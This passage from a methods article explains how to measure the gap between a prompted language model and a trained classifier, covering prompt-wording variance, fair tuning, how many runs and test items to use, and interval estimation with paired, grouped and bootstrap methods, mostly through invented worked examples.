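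There is little evidence on how much answer parsing affects scores. Evaluation programs differ in how they format the prompt, run the model and extract the answer from its text. One model scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with another, but this is a difference of four answers in 90, from three seeds of 30 problems. Parsing still deserves attention because a trained classifier always returns one of the allowed labels, so extraction errors lower only the prompted model's score and inflate the gap.

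Version changes are the hardest to detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 7 to 11 macro-F1 points below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three prompts. Few providers would make so large a switch without changing the model's name, but the example shows that a newer version can be worse at a particular task. More calls do not help, because every call after the switch uses the new version. Hardware can have the same effect. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one model on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on the 30 problems, although chance differences between sampling seeds could plausibly explain about half of that.

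### A typical prompt or the best one

Researchers disagree about what to do with this spread. Some treat the prompts as a random sample of all wordings with the same meaning and report the mean and spread of their results, while others tune the prompt and report the one that did best on separate development data.

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for choosing how many rewordings of a prompt to sample. They run a reference model that is inexpensive to use on 100 rewordings and treat its mean score as the true value. They then find the smallest sample of rewordings whose mean and variance are very likely to fall within 0.01 of the values for all 100. This size differed by model and benchmark, so no single number of prompts works for every evaluation. On their benchmarks, the size found for a smaller model was a safe upper estimate for a larger model in the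 same family, so the calculation can be done on the smaller model to reduce expense.

If scores follow a bell curve, a team can estimate how many wordings to average without testing 100 rewordings. The mean of W wordings will lie within one point of the true mean 90% of the time when W is about (1.645 × SD)², with the SD in points. That gives 14 wordings for the five invented prompts, whose SD was 2.2, compared with 3 for an SD of 1 and 44 for an SD of 4.

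Li and colleagues reach a stable mean in fewer runs by drawing a new combination of wording, format, option labels and worked examples for every test item. A fixed prompt shifts the results on many items in the same direction, and these shifts can cancel when each item gets its own draw. They needed about 3 runs instead of about 6.5 to bring the SD of the mean down to 2 points. However, runs done this way no longer show how much better or worse the results could be for a user who settles on one prompt, so a team that wants to report that spread has to keep each prompt fixed within a run.

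The sampling view suits claims about what an ordinary user will get. Li and colleagues argue that the best and worst prompts may not reflect real use, where prompts are diverse and spontaneous. The weakness of this view is that somebody has to choose the pool of wordings, and a team could lower the prompted model's average just by adding clumsy ones.

When comparing a prompted model with a trained predictor, tuning the prompt wording is usually fairer than averaging over wordings. Papers don't usually report a classifier's average score over all reasonable learning rates. If the classifier's settings come from a search, the prompt should too. A paper can also report the mean and spread over wordings alongside the tuned result to show how much the search mattered.

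### Tuning both sides equally

The tuning view fails if the team picks the prompt by its test score. Suppose it runs several prompts on the test items and reports the highest score. That score is an upper bound on what a choice made from the same list without the test labels would have scored on those items. As with a seed chosen on test data, it also overstates performance on new items. In the invented example, the classifier leads the five prompts by 2 points on average but trails the best of them by 1 point.

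Gupta and colleagues chose three prompts in a pilot on 30 reports, then tested six models with each prompt on all 428 reports. They used the best of the 18 combinations, at 81.5% accuracy, as their prompt-only baseline. They then designed a multi-step method by studying errors on the same reports, and its best version reached 82.7%, a gain of five reports. Both figures are the highest of several test scores. They also tried the new method on 30 fresh reports, which is the right kind of check, but the sample is too small to confirm a gain of that size.

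Choosing a prompt on development data works only if there is enough of it. With 100 labelled reviews, the SE of an accuracy of 81% is 3.9 points, well above the 2.2-point SD between prompts, so picking the winner on those reviews is not much better than picking a prompt at random. With 2,000 reviews, the SE falls to 0.9 points and the comparison becomes informative, but the team could have used those 2,000 labels to train the classifier.

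Matching the effort therefore starts with giving both sides the same labeled examples, say 500. The classifier might train on 400 and use 100 to choose its settings, while the prompt search can use all 500 to choose a prompt, or put a few into the prompt as worked examples. Both sides then get the same number of attempts, say 20 settings and 20 prompts, and the same metric for picking the winner. Every discarded wording counts as an attempt, including any tried before logging began.

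The same number of attempts takes different amounts of computation and labor for the two methods. Trying 20 settings for a logistic regression takes seconds, while testing 20 prompts on 500 reviews takes 10,000 model calls and a day of someone's work. There is no way to convert one kind of effort into the other, so it makes sense to report the attempts, calls and working hours for both methods.

The search should also cover settings other than the wording. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points on the small benchmarks, and they advise tuning it for each model. This tuning also needs separate data, because choosing a temperature on the 30 test problems biases the result in the same way as choosing a prompt on them.

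Combining prompts is another form of tuning. Pietroń and colleagues took a vote across their four prompts for each item, breaking ties by the model's stated certainty. This scored 4.5 points higher than the average single prompt on one collection and 2.8 points higher on the other. Because voting takes several model calls per item, the fair comparison is with a vote among several trained classifiers.

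The team repeats the prompt search in every run so that the run-to-run variation includes it. Each run draws a new set of 500 labels, uses them to choose a prompt, and scores that prompt on the test items. The spread of these scores reflects the whole prompting procedure, so the team can compare it with the spread of the trained classifier's scores, since each classifier run also repeats its own search.

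### A minimum protocol

The team should call a dated model version, such as deepseek-r1-0528, and record the dates of its calls. If the provider offers only an undated name, the team can send the first 100 items again at the end of the study. If calls made minutes apart agree on 98% of items but calls made weeks apart agree on only 85%, the model behind the name has probably changed.

It should write at least five wordings before seeing any test score, vary the output format among them, and draw new worked examples for each if the prompt uses any. It should then repeat the calls for at least one wording three times, even at temperature zero, to learn how much repetition alone moves the score. Beyond that, new wordings are a better use of calls than repeats. With W wordings and C calls per item for each,

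Var(mean) = (variance between wordings)/W + (variance between repeated calls)/(W × C).

If the standard deviation is 2.2 points between prompt wordings and 0.5 points between repeated calls, testing five wordings with three calls each per review gives a standard error of 0.99 points. Testing fifteen wordings with one call each per review lowers it to 0.58 points. On 1,000 reviews, both designs use 15,000 calls.

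The last requirement is a log of every failure, whether a timeout, a refusal or an answer the parser could not read. Dropping these items would leave the two methods with different test sets, and the dropped items may well be the hard ones. Bozzolan and colleagues handle timeouts by reporting each score as an interval, with the low end counting all the missing answers as wrong and the high end counting them all as right. For one model, on websites with generic addresses such as .com, the interval for macro-F1 ran from 0.42 to 0.49, wider than many of the gaps that papers report. A team that needs a single figure can count failures as wrong, as Gupta and colleagues do, and report the number of failures next to it. Teams should also keep the raw text of every answer, so that anyone who finds a mistake in the parser can rescore the answers without calling a model that may no longer exist.

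## Choosing the number of runs and test items

After deciding what each run will vary, a team has to choose the number of runs and test items. Runs and items reduce different parts of the uncertainty in the gap between the prompted model and the trained predictor, so extra seeds cannot make up for a small test set.

### Three terms

Treat one run of each method as a pair. For pair r and test item m, let d(r, m) be 1 if only the trained predictor is right, −1 if only the prompted model is right, and 0 otherwise. The measured gap is the average of d over all R pairs and M items. Each d is the true gap plus three deviations:

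d(r, m) = gap + a(r) + b(m) + c(r, m).

The first, a(r), shifts a whole run, as a lucky training draw or a weak prompt would. The second, b(m), belongs to the item and is the same in every run. An item that is equally hard for both methods adds nothing to it, so b(m) only reflects items that suit one method better than the other. The third, c(r, m), is the interaction, such as one particular fit happening to get one particular review right. If the deviations are independent, averaging shrinks each one by the number of separate draws behind it:

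Var(measured gap) ≈ V_run/R + V_item/M + V_int/(R × M).

The middle term does not contain R, so adding seeds can only reduce the variance towards V_item/M. A small test set therefore limits how far extra seeds can reduce the uncertainty. Psychologists face the same limit when every participant responds to the same stimuli. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that, as the number of participants grows, power (the chance of detecting a real effect) then approaches a maximum that depends on the stimuli.

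This floor does not show up in the SD between runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that a test set that happens to favour one method shifts all of that method's runs together, and adding runs does not shrink the shift. A team can ignore the middle term only if it limits its claim to those exact test items.

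In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured all three terms for two small agents that learn to find an object in a grid world. He trained each agent with 30 seeds and tested it on 64 maps. For the weaker agent, the variation between maps alone gives a 95% interval of about ±7.4 points, so with 64 maps, no number of seeds would be enough to estimate its success rate on new maps to within 5 points. Estimating the gap between the two agents to within 5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only the 64 maps and 178 if it covers new ones.

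### A planning calculation

In the invented review example, the variance between runs on the 1,000 test reviews is 2.5 squared points for the classifier and 5.0 for the prompts, so the gap between one run of each has a variance of 7.5. Part of that is interaction, V_int, which the team can estimate from how often two runs of the same method disagree. If a method gets an item right with probability p, one run's result has variance p(1 − p) and two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the variance is half the disagreement rate. If two fits of the classifier disagree on 7% of reviews and two prompts disagree on 11%, V_int is about 0.035 + 0.055 = 0.09, or 900 squared points.

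Dividing 900 by 1,000 reviews gives 0.9, which leaves V_run = 7.5 − 0.9 = 6.6. The item-by-item differences in the first pair of runs had a variance of 0.149. Taking away the 0.09 leaves 0.059 for V_item, or 590 squared points. The three SDs are 2.6 points between runs, 24 between items and 30 for the interaction, and

Var(measured gap) ≈ 6.6/R + 590/M + 900/(R × M).

With five runs and 1,000 reviews the terms are 1.3, 0.6 and 0.2, and the SE of the gap is 1.4 points.

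The team then chooses the smallest gap it cares about. A test with a 5% false-positive rate will detect that gap in at least 80% of studies only if the gap is at least 2.8 SEs (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80%). The table gives the number of runs each method needs to meet this threshold.

| Test items | To detect 5 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | impossible | impossible |
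| 1,000 | 3 | 14 | impossible |
| 2,000 | 3 | 9 | 33 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 7 | 18 |

With 1,000 reviews, no number of runs would be enough to reliably detect the 2-point difference between the mean scores in the example. The smallest entries are too low because the calculation treats the SDs as known. Knopov and Shvai, who calculate how many runs are needed to show that two methods are equally good, recommend using at least five.

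Miller gives the equivalent formula for two prompted models that answer each question several times. In his example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

### How little a few runs reveal about an SD

A plan depends on accurate SDs, and a few runs give a poor estimate of an SD. For normally distributed scores, GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, tabulates the 95% interval for the true SD. The last column of the table below adds the half-width of the 95% interval for the mean.

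| Runs | True SD, as a multiple of the observed SD | Half-width for the mean, in observed SDs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 31.9 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.29 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.39 | 0.41 |

The classifier's SD of 1.6 points came from five runs, so the true SD could plausibly be from about 1 to 4.5 points. The required number of runs grows with the square of the SD, so the team might need a third as many runs as it calculated, or eight times as many.

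Knopov and Shvai use an earlier study by Knopov as an example. It compared two versions of an image model, each trained twice, and aimed to show that their AUROCs differed by less than 0.01. With two runs per method, the chance of success was about 3%. Knopov and Shvai's formula gives 12 runs per method, but it uses an SD estimated from those same four runs, and the 95% interval for the required number of runs per method is 4 to 3,542.

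Many papers use three seeds. In the invented example, three runs of each method would put an interval of about ±4.4 points around the gap, before counting the item term. Three seeds are therefore enough only when the gap is several times the SD, and the SD has to be estimated from something other than those three runs. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that three seeds would detect a 20-point gap between his agents, while a 10-point gap would take 11 seeds and a 5-point gap would take 43. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) trains every model with three seeds and appropriately claims that it can rule out a large effect but not a smaller one.

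Agreement among a few seeds is weak evidence that one method is better. If two methods are equally good, one of them will win all three runs a quarter of the time. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) notes that even a unanimous result over four seeds cannot reach p < 0.05 on a two-sided sign test, which counts only wins and losses. Reaching that threshold takes at least six seeds. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) found that several patterns seen with three seeds vanished or reversed with 100.

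Teams can sometimes estimate an SD more precisely by pooling the variance of several configurations, without running any one of them more times. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained 16 configurations of a small language model, one of them five times and the rest twice each. Two runs give a very imprecise SD, but pooling all 16 configurations gives as much information about it as 20 runs of one configuration, which puts the true SD between about 0.76 and 1.46 times the estimate. Pooling assumes that every configuration has the same SD, which is plausible for similar settings on one task but not across tasks, as the fine-tuning results of Bui and colleagues show.

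Wang shows how to estimate the noise from a prompted model's sampling using its individual answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions five times each, with a 50% chance of getting each one right. A team could calculate the variance of the five total scores, or calculate the variance on each question and average the 100 results. The second estimate is about 500 times less variable. Training seeds and prompt wordings shift many answers together, so measuring their effect still takes more runs or more wordings. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial with simulated ratings, estimates the variance between three language models at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

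### How noisy real benchmarks are

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models, question by question, across many benchmarks. For each pair he calculated the total noise in the gap between the two models. Where models had answered each question several times, he also split this total into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the models' sampling. Data noise corresponds to the item term, and prediction noise corresponds to the interaction term because each answer is a separate draw.

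Before collecting any data, a team can roughly estimate the total standard error (SE) of the gap between one run of each method. If a model has accuracy p on N questions, the SE of its paired gap to a similar model is usually close to √[p(1 − p)/N]. For an accuracy of 84% on 1,000 questions, this gives 1.2 points, the same as the paired calculation for the invented example.

Prediction noise usually contributed more to the standard error (SE) than the choice of questions did. On MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 sampled answers each, the SE from the choice of questions was typically less than half the SE from sampling answers. Averaging several answers per question therefore helps a lot, and pairing also helps. Wang illustrates both with two models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems.

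| Analysis | SE of the gap, in points | Smallest gap with p < 0.05, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

The last column gives the smallest gap that would reach significance. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap, the true gap must be about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 3 to 6 points in the best case.

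A comparison between a trained predictor and a prompted model will probably gain less from averaging. Wang attributes the low data noise to similarities among language models, which are trained on similar data with similar methods and tend to do badly on the same questions. A logistic regression that counts words will get different reviews wrong than a language model does, and those differences add to V_item, which averaging cannot reduce. The balance between prediction noise and data noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed the same.

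Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, asks how many items a benchmark needs to separate two models that sit close together in a ranking. With V_d as the variance of the item-by-item differences, the number of items for 80% power is

N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V_d / gap².

He calls a gap resolved if the benchmark has at least N* items. For the first pair of runs in the invented example, V_d is 0.149 and the gap is 0.03, so N* is about 1,300. The test set has 1,000 reviews, so the gap is unresolved even though its 95% interval excludes zero. If the true gap were 0.03, a second study with 1,000 new reviews would find a significant difference only about 69% of the time.

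Kotawala applied this to two public leaderboards. On the first, he compared five models on each of four tasks, and 11 of the 40 pairs were unresolved. These were all seven pairs with gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. On the second, he compared neighbouring pairs among the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, and four of the nine pairs were unresolved.

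That count rose to six when he allowed for the questions coming from 14 subjects. If one model's lead comes mostly from a few subjects, the questions within a subject are not independent evidence. One pair with a gap of 6.6 points needed 432 questions if they were independent and 13,621 once he allowed for subjects. The number needed also depends on how much the models' answers overlap. A 1.2-point gap between two very similar models needed 2,327 questions, while a 1.9-point gap between two less similar models needed 39,009. A trained predictor and a prompted model are more like the less similar pair.

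These figures are also a lower bound for comparisons between methods, because Kotawala treats each model as fixed and includes no term for variance between runs. When planning a comparison, the team should set the gap in the formula to the smallest difference that matters to it. If it uses the gap it has just observed, N* adds no information beyond the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges for single pairs.

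He also warns that several common sample-size calculators assume two separate sets of items, and that users may try to correct for pairing by multiplying the answer by one minus the correlation between the models' results. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, this gives 515 items instead of the correct 1,028.

### Spending less

The first way to save is to set each method's number of runs according to its variance and its cost. If the trained predictor gets R_T runs and the prompted model R_P, the run-to-run variance of the gap is 2.5/R_T + 5.0/R_P in the invented example. For a fixed budget, this variance is lowest when each method's number of runs is proportional to its SD divided by the square root of its cost per run. When both methods cost the same per run, the gain is negligible, because 8 training runs and 12 prompted runs give a variance only 3% lower than 10 of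 each. If a training run costs nine times as much as a prompted run, a budget of 60 units covers six runs of each, with a variance of 1.25, or 5 training runs and 15 prompted runs, with a variance of 0.83.

Extra runs add little information if they repeat a source of variation that the study has already sampled. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of agents that write to their own memory, ran five models on each of nine seeds. The seed determined the topic, and the topic largely determined the outcome for all five models, so the 45 runs carried about as much information as 12 independent ones. More seeds and fewer models would have been a better design. With only the first three seeds, the topic appeared to explain 2% of the variance, compared with 69% with all nine.

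*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds, from which the team estimates the SD of the difference and calculates the final number of seeds. Knopov and Shvai find that using the upper end of the SD's interval in this calculation, instead of the estimate itself, makes the main study much less likely to be too small.

Early stopping can also save runs if the team writes down the rule before the first result. A team that tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant difference, will declare a winner between two identical methods about 14% of the time. Valid rules for repeated testing require stronger evidence. For the MMLU-Pro rankings, Kotawala finds that a rule that stays valid however often the team checks roughly doubles the number of items needed. Savings also depend on how close the models'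 scores are. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that comparing two close models may require almost the full set of items.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists other rules, such as stopping when the interval is narrow enough, when the methods are clearly equivalent, or when a meaningful difference has become unlikely. The interval-width rule suits these comparisons best because it doesn't depend on which method is ahead. It still needs a minimum number of runs, since three runs can lie close together by luck and trigger the rule too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that if a team stops partway through the test items, the items must come in random order and the model must not change during the evaluation.

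Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, proposes a way to compare models more precisely without extra runs. If a run's validation loss a third of the way through training partly predicts its final accuracy, subtracting the predictable part from each score, separately for each model, removes some of the variance and leaves the gap between models unchanged. Huang trained three image models 50 times on each of three datasets. With all 50 runs, the interval for the gap narrowed in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%. With 10 runs, it widened in all nine, because ten runs are too few to estimate the relationship between loss and accuracy. Searching the logs for the statistic that best predicted accuracy gave worse results for six of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

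Even the best of these results is equivalent to only about 20% more runs, and a team that can do 50 runs rarely needs the improvement. The method also doesn't help with the prompted model, which has no training logs, or with the item term. For the invented team, labelling another 1,000 test reviews would cut the runs needed to detect a 3-point gap from 14 to 9 per method.

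## Computing the gap and its uncertainty

After the runs, a team has a table of results for each method, with one row per run and one column per test item. A new invented example shows how to compute a gap and an interval from the two tables. The test has 500 items, and each answer earns no marks, half a mark or a full mark. The team trains a classifier five times, drawing a fresh set of 1,000 labelled examples each time. It also tunes one prompt on separate data and runs it five times. Scores are percentages of the available marks.

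| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 84.1 | 81.9 | 85.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 1.92 |
| Prompted | 80.5 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 0.27 |

The gap is 83.2 − 80.6 = 2.6 points.

### One gap, two intervals

The spread of the runs alone gives

SE = √(1.92²/5 + 0.27²/5) = √(0.74 + 0.015) = 0.87 points.

The multiplier for the interval depends on the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much data lies behind the SDs. Welch's method, the standard one for two groups with unequal spread, calculates them as

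df = (0.74 + 0.015)² / (0.74²/4 + 0.015²/4) = 4.2.

That is close to the 4 degrees of freedom of the trained runs, which account for nearly all the uncertainty. The multiplier is 2.74, so the 95% interval is 2.6 ± 2.4 points, or 0.2 to 5.0 points.

The team then adds the uncertainty from the choice of items. For each item it averages the marks over the five trained runs and subtracts the average over the five prompted runs. The mean of these 500 differences is again the gap. Suppose their SD is 0.42 marks. Their mean then has an SE of 0.42/√500 = 0.019 marks, or 1.9 points, and

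SE = √(0.87² + 1.88²) = 2.1 points.

The interval widens to 2.6 ± 4.1, or −1.5 to 6.7 points. The multiplier is close to 1.96 because most of the uncertainty now comes from the 500 items rather than the five runs.

Both intervals are right, but they answer different questions.

| Uncertainty included | SE | 95% interval | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.9 | 0.2 to 5.0 | Training this way beats this prompt on these 500 items |
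| Items | 1.9 | −1.1 to 6.3 | These five fitted classifiers, on average, beat this prompt on similar items |
| Runs and items | 2.1 | −1.5 to 6.7 | Training this way beats this prompt on similar items |

The first claim holds, and the other two are unproven. The team could probably establish the broadest claim faster by adding items than by adding runs. If the gap and the SDs stayed the same, about 2,400 items would be enough for its interval to exclude zero. None of the three intervals accounts for variation across prompts, because all five prompted runs used the same prompt.

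The wider interval is useful even though nobody drew the benchmark's items at random from a larger population. A post by the job-search company Indeed interprets the interval for a fixed or hand-picked test set as showing how sensitive the result is to the particular items in it. In the example the result is very sensitive, which a reader would want to know.

The simple sum slightly overstates the uncertainty because it counts the interaction (chance differences in which items each fit gets right) twice, once in the spread between runs and once in the spread between items. If two fits disagree on a tenth of the items, counting the interaction once lowers the SE from 2.07 to 2.02.

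The team should average each item's marks across runs rather than take a majority vote. If a model is right 70% of the time on every item, the majority of three runs is right about 78% of the time, so a vote measures the accuracy of the combined runs instead of a single run. In Indeed's simulations with 200 inputs, intervals built on a vote of five contained the true single-run accuracy in none of 2,000 trials.

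### Why the runs are not extra items

Five runs on 500 items produce 2,500 item differences, but these should not be treated as 2,500 separate items. Miller rejects this kind of pooling because several answers to one question are not independent draws. With the same 10% disagreement between fits, pooling gives an SE of 0.9 points and an interval of 0.8 to 4.4, less than half as wide as the correct one.

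Treating related trials as independent can make intervals much too narrow. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) studied language models playing strategic games, and many of its repeated trials shared a prompt and a game. When it resampled whole groups of trials, the intervals were a median of 4.1 times wider than when it treated the trials as independent.

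Pooling does little harm in one case. If items hardly differ in which method they favour, almost all the noise comes from sampling answers, and a repeated call is nearly as good as a new item. Indeed measures this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variance that lies between items. With k runs, the interval shrinks to

√[(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k]

of its single-run width. The post compared prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning with prompts that ask for a direct answer, on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. For Qwen 3 8B, ρ was 0.02, and five runs cut the width to 46%, close to the 45% that five times as many items would give. For Gemma 3 12B, ρ was 0.89, and five runs cut it only to 97%. A trained predictor and a prompted model tend to fail on different items, so their ρ is likely to be high.

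### Resampling runs and items together

The formulas above work for averages. Macro-F1 and similar scores are not simple averages over items, so a team needs the bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many resampled versions of the data. The two-way version resamples runs and items together:

1. Draw 500 items with replacement, and use the same draw for both methods.
2. Draw five trained runs with replacement, and separately five prompted runs.
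3. Compute both scores from the drawn runs and items, and record the gap.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded gaps as the interval.

If a run is drawn three times and an item twice, that run's answer to that item counts six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) describes the same counting for people responding to a list of words.

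*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) analyses resampling rows and columns separately in large tables such as film ratings. In a Netflix dataset of 100 million ratings, resampling single ratings understates the variance due to films by a factor of about 56,000, because it ignores how many ratings each film has. Resampling rows and columns separately avoids this problem but is not exact, and McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling method can be. In Owen's large tables the separate resampling is conservative, overstating the interaction part of the variance by up to a factor of three.

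With only five runs, the bootstrap also has an error in the other direction. Resampling five runs reproduces on average only four fifths of their variance, and the percentiles do not include Welch's larger multiplier. Bootstrapping the runs alone would give about ±1.5 points in the example instead of ±2.4. When items are resampled too, the two errors nearly cancel and the SE is again about 2.1. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that this method is valid for averages and smooth functions of them, but only as the numbers of rows and columns both grow. When the run term dominates, Welch's formula is safer.

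A third source of variation, such as several human graders, requires a small change to the bootstrap. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, give every run, item and grader its own random weight, for example 0 or 2 with equal chance, and weight each mark by the product of its three weights. The resulting uncertainty estimate is conservative, because it can overstate the variance specific to a single combination of run, item and grader by up to a factor of seven.

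Another option is to fit a statistical model to the marks. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, use linear mixed-effects models, which split each mark into a method's average, random effects and a residual. They fit the model with and without a difference between methods and test which fits better. Their simplest model has one random effect, for how hard each item is. The invented team would need two more, one for the run and one for how much each item favours one method. Without them, five answers to one item would count as separate evidence, and the result would be almost the same as pooling.

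### Items that come in groups

Test items often arrive in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and questions from one group are not independent evidence. Miller adapts the paired SE to this case. With d as the difference on one item and M as the number of items,

SE² = (1/M²) × Σ over groups [Σ over items in the group (d − mean d)]².

The formula adds the deviations within each group before squaring them. If the same method does better on every item in a group, the deviations accumulate and the SE rises. If the deviations are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the SE stays close to the ordinary SE.

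Miller calculated both the ordinary and the grouped SE for the scores of Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the grouped SE was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, a reading test like DROP, it was only 1.1 times as large, so the number of questions per group does not by itself determine how much grouping increases the SE.

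Suppose the 500 invented items come from 100 documents with five items each, and the differences for two items from the same document have a correlation of 0.25. The variance of the item term then doubles (1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2), which raises the SE of the gap from 2.1 to 2.8 points and widens the interval to −2.9 to 8.1.

In the bootstrap, the team draws documents instead of items and takes all the items of each drawn document. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, likewise resamples 30 questions instead of their 180 paraphrases (six per question). Some analysts also resample the items within each drawn group. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that this extra step improves accuracy when each person in the data wrote a moderate number of texts, but makes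 the intervals too wide when each wrote only a few. Indeed also found the intervals too wide with two to five answers per input, where 95% intervals contained the true value about 99% of the time.

Anglin's simulations also show that a formula for grouped data must adjust both the effective number of items and the degrees of freedom. With 500 items from ten documents, the multiplier should be about 2.26 instead of 1.96, because ten groups leave only nine degrees of freedom.

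### When runs can be paired

Items can always be paired if both methods answered them, but runs usually can't. In the example, trained run 1 and prompted run 1 share only a number. If the team pairs the runs by number anyway, the five differences are 3.6, 1.0, 5.4, −0.1 and 3.1, and the run-only interval becomes −0.1 to 5.3, which includes zero. If it first sorts both rows from highest to lowest, the interval is 0.5 to 4.7. Because the order is arbitrary, a team that pairs unrelated runs can choose which interval to report.

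Pairing is legitimate when the seed fixes a data draw that both methods use. For example, draw 1 might supply 1,000 labels that the classifier trains on and the prompt search uses to choose a prompt. An unrepresentative draw could then hurt both methods, and subtracting run by run removes the shared part:

Var(difference) = Var(trained) + Var(prompted) − 2 × Cov(trained, prompted).

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) tested seed reuse in an economic simulation and found that it lowers the variance only when the outcomes are positively correlated. Without correlation, a paired design has the same variance as independent runs. With few runs, pairing can even widen the confidence interval, because five pairs leave 4 degrees of freedom, while two independent groups of five with equal variance have 8. At that sample size, the correlation has to exceed about 0.3 before the paired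 interval is narrower. When the methods share draws, a two-way bootstrap resamples the run numbers once and uses them for both methods.

The runs also have to be scored on the same test items, even when they cannot be paired. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods in which models learn from their own answers, initially scored its first seed on a full set of problems and the next two on only 175 of them, so a difference between seeds could have come from the different problem sets. Rescoring the first seed on the same 175 problems ruled this out and needed no new model calls. One method then changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points across the three seeds, and the audit reports all three changes without pooling the seeds into one p-value.

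### Repeated splits of one dataset

Teams with a single dataset often split it into training and test parts many times and score both methods on each split. The scores are not independent, because the training parts share examples and so do the test parts. A plain paired t-test assumes independence, so its standard error is too small.

Let J be the number of splits, s² the variance of the differences between the methods across splits, and ρ now the correlation between the differences on two splits. As with runs that share one hyperparameter search, correlated differences lie closer together than independent ones, so s² is on average only (1 − ρ) times the true variance V of a single difference. Putting s²/(1 − ρ) in place of V in the earlier formula for the mean of correlated runs gives

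Var(mean) = s² × [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)].

The data do not give ρ directly. In 2003 Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed setting it to the test set's share of the dataset, which makes the last term n_test/n_train. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through a case with 50 splits, 90% of the data used for training, a mean difference of 0.025 and an SD of 0.040. The uncorrected test gives t = 4.42 and p = 0.00006. The correction raises the SE from 0.0057 to 0.0145, which lowers t to 1.73 and raises p to 0.091.

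Adding splits reduces only the 1/J part, so with an 80/20 split the SE can never fall below half of s. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) notes that only more subjects would raise its test statistic, and cites a proof that no estimator of cross-validation variance is unbiased in every case.

The correction is a rule of thumb and is usually conservative. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) applied it to 100 splits of each of four datasets and calls it conservative. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) derives a case in which the correction overstates the variance with three or more folds, while the uncorrected test understates it whenever the folds are positively correlated. The same paper also notes that no variance correction helps if the estimate does not follow a normal distribution.

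The rule is much too cautious when each run uses only a small part of a large pool. Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled examples, and each run trains on 1,000 and tests on 500. The ratio n_test/n_train is 0.5, although two runs share only a tenth of their training examples and a twentieth of their test items. *Beyond Differences* (2026) estimates the correlation from the overlap instead:

ρ = (test overlap × share of variance due to the test draw) + (training overlap × the rest).

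For the invented pool, ρ lies between 0.05 and 0.10, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is at most 0.11.

Re-splitting is still worthwhile. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) used simulated data to compare 20 fresh splits with 20 training runs on one frozen split. Repeating training on the frozen split cut the variance by a factor of 2.1 for a small neural network, but not at all for ridge regression or for extra trees, a method related to random forests. The remaining variance came from the error that every fit makes on that particular split.

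### Small test sets

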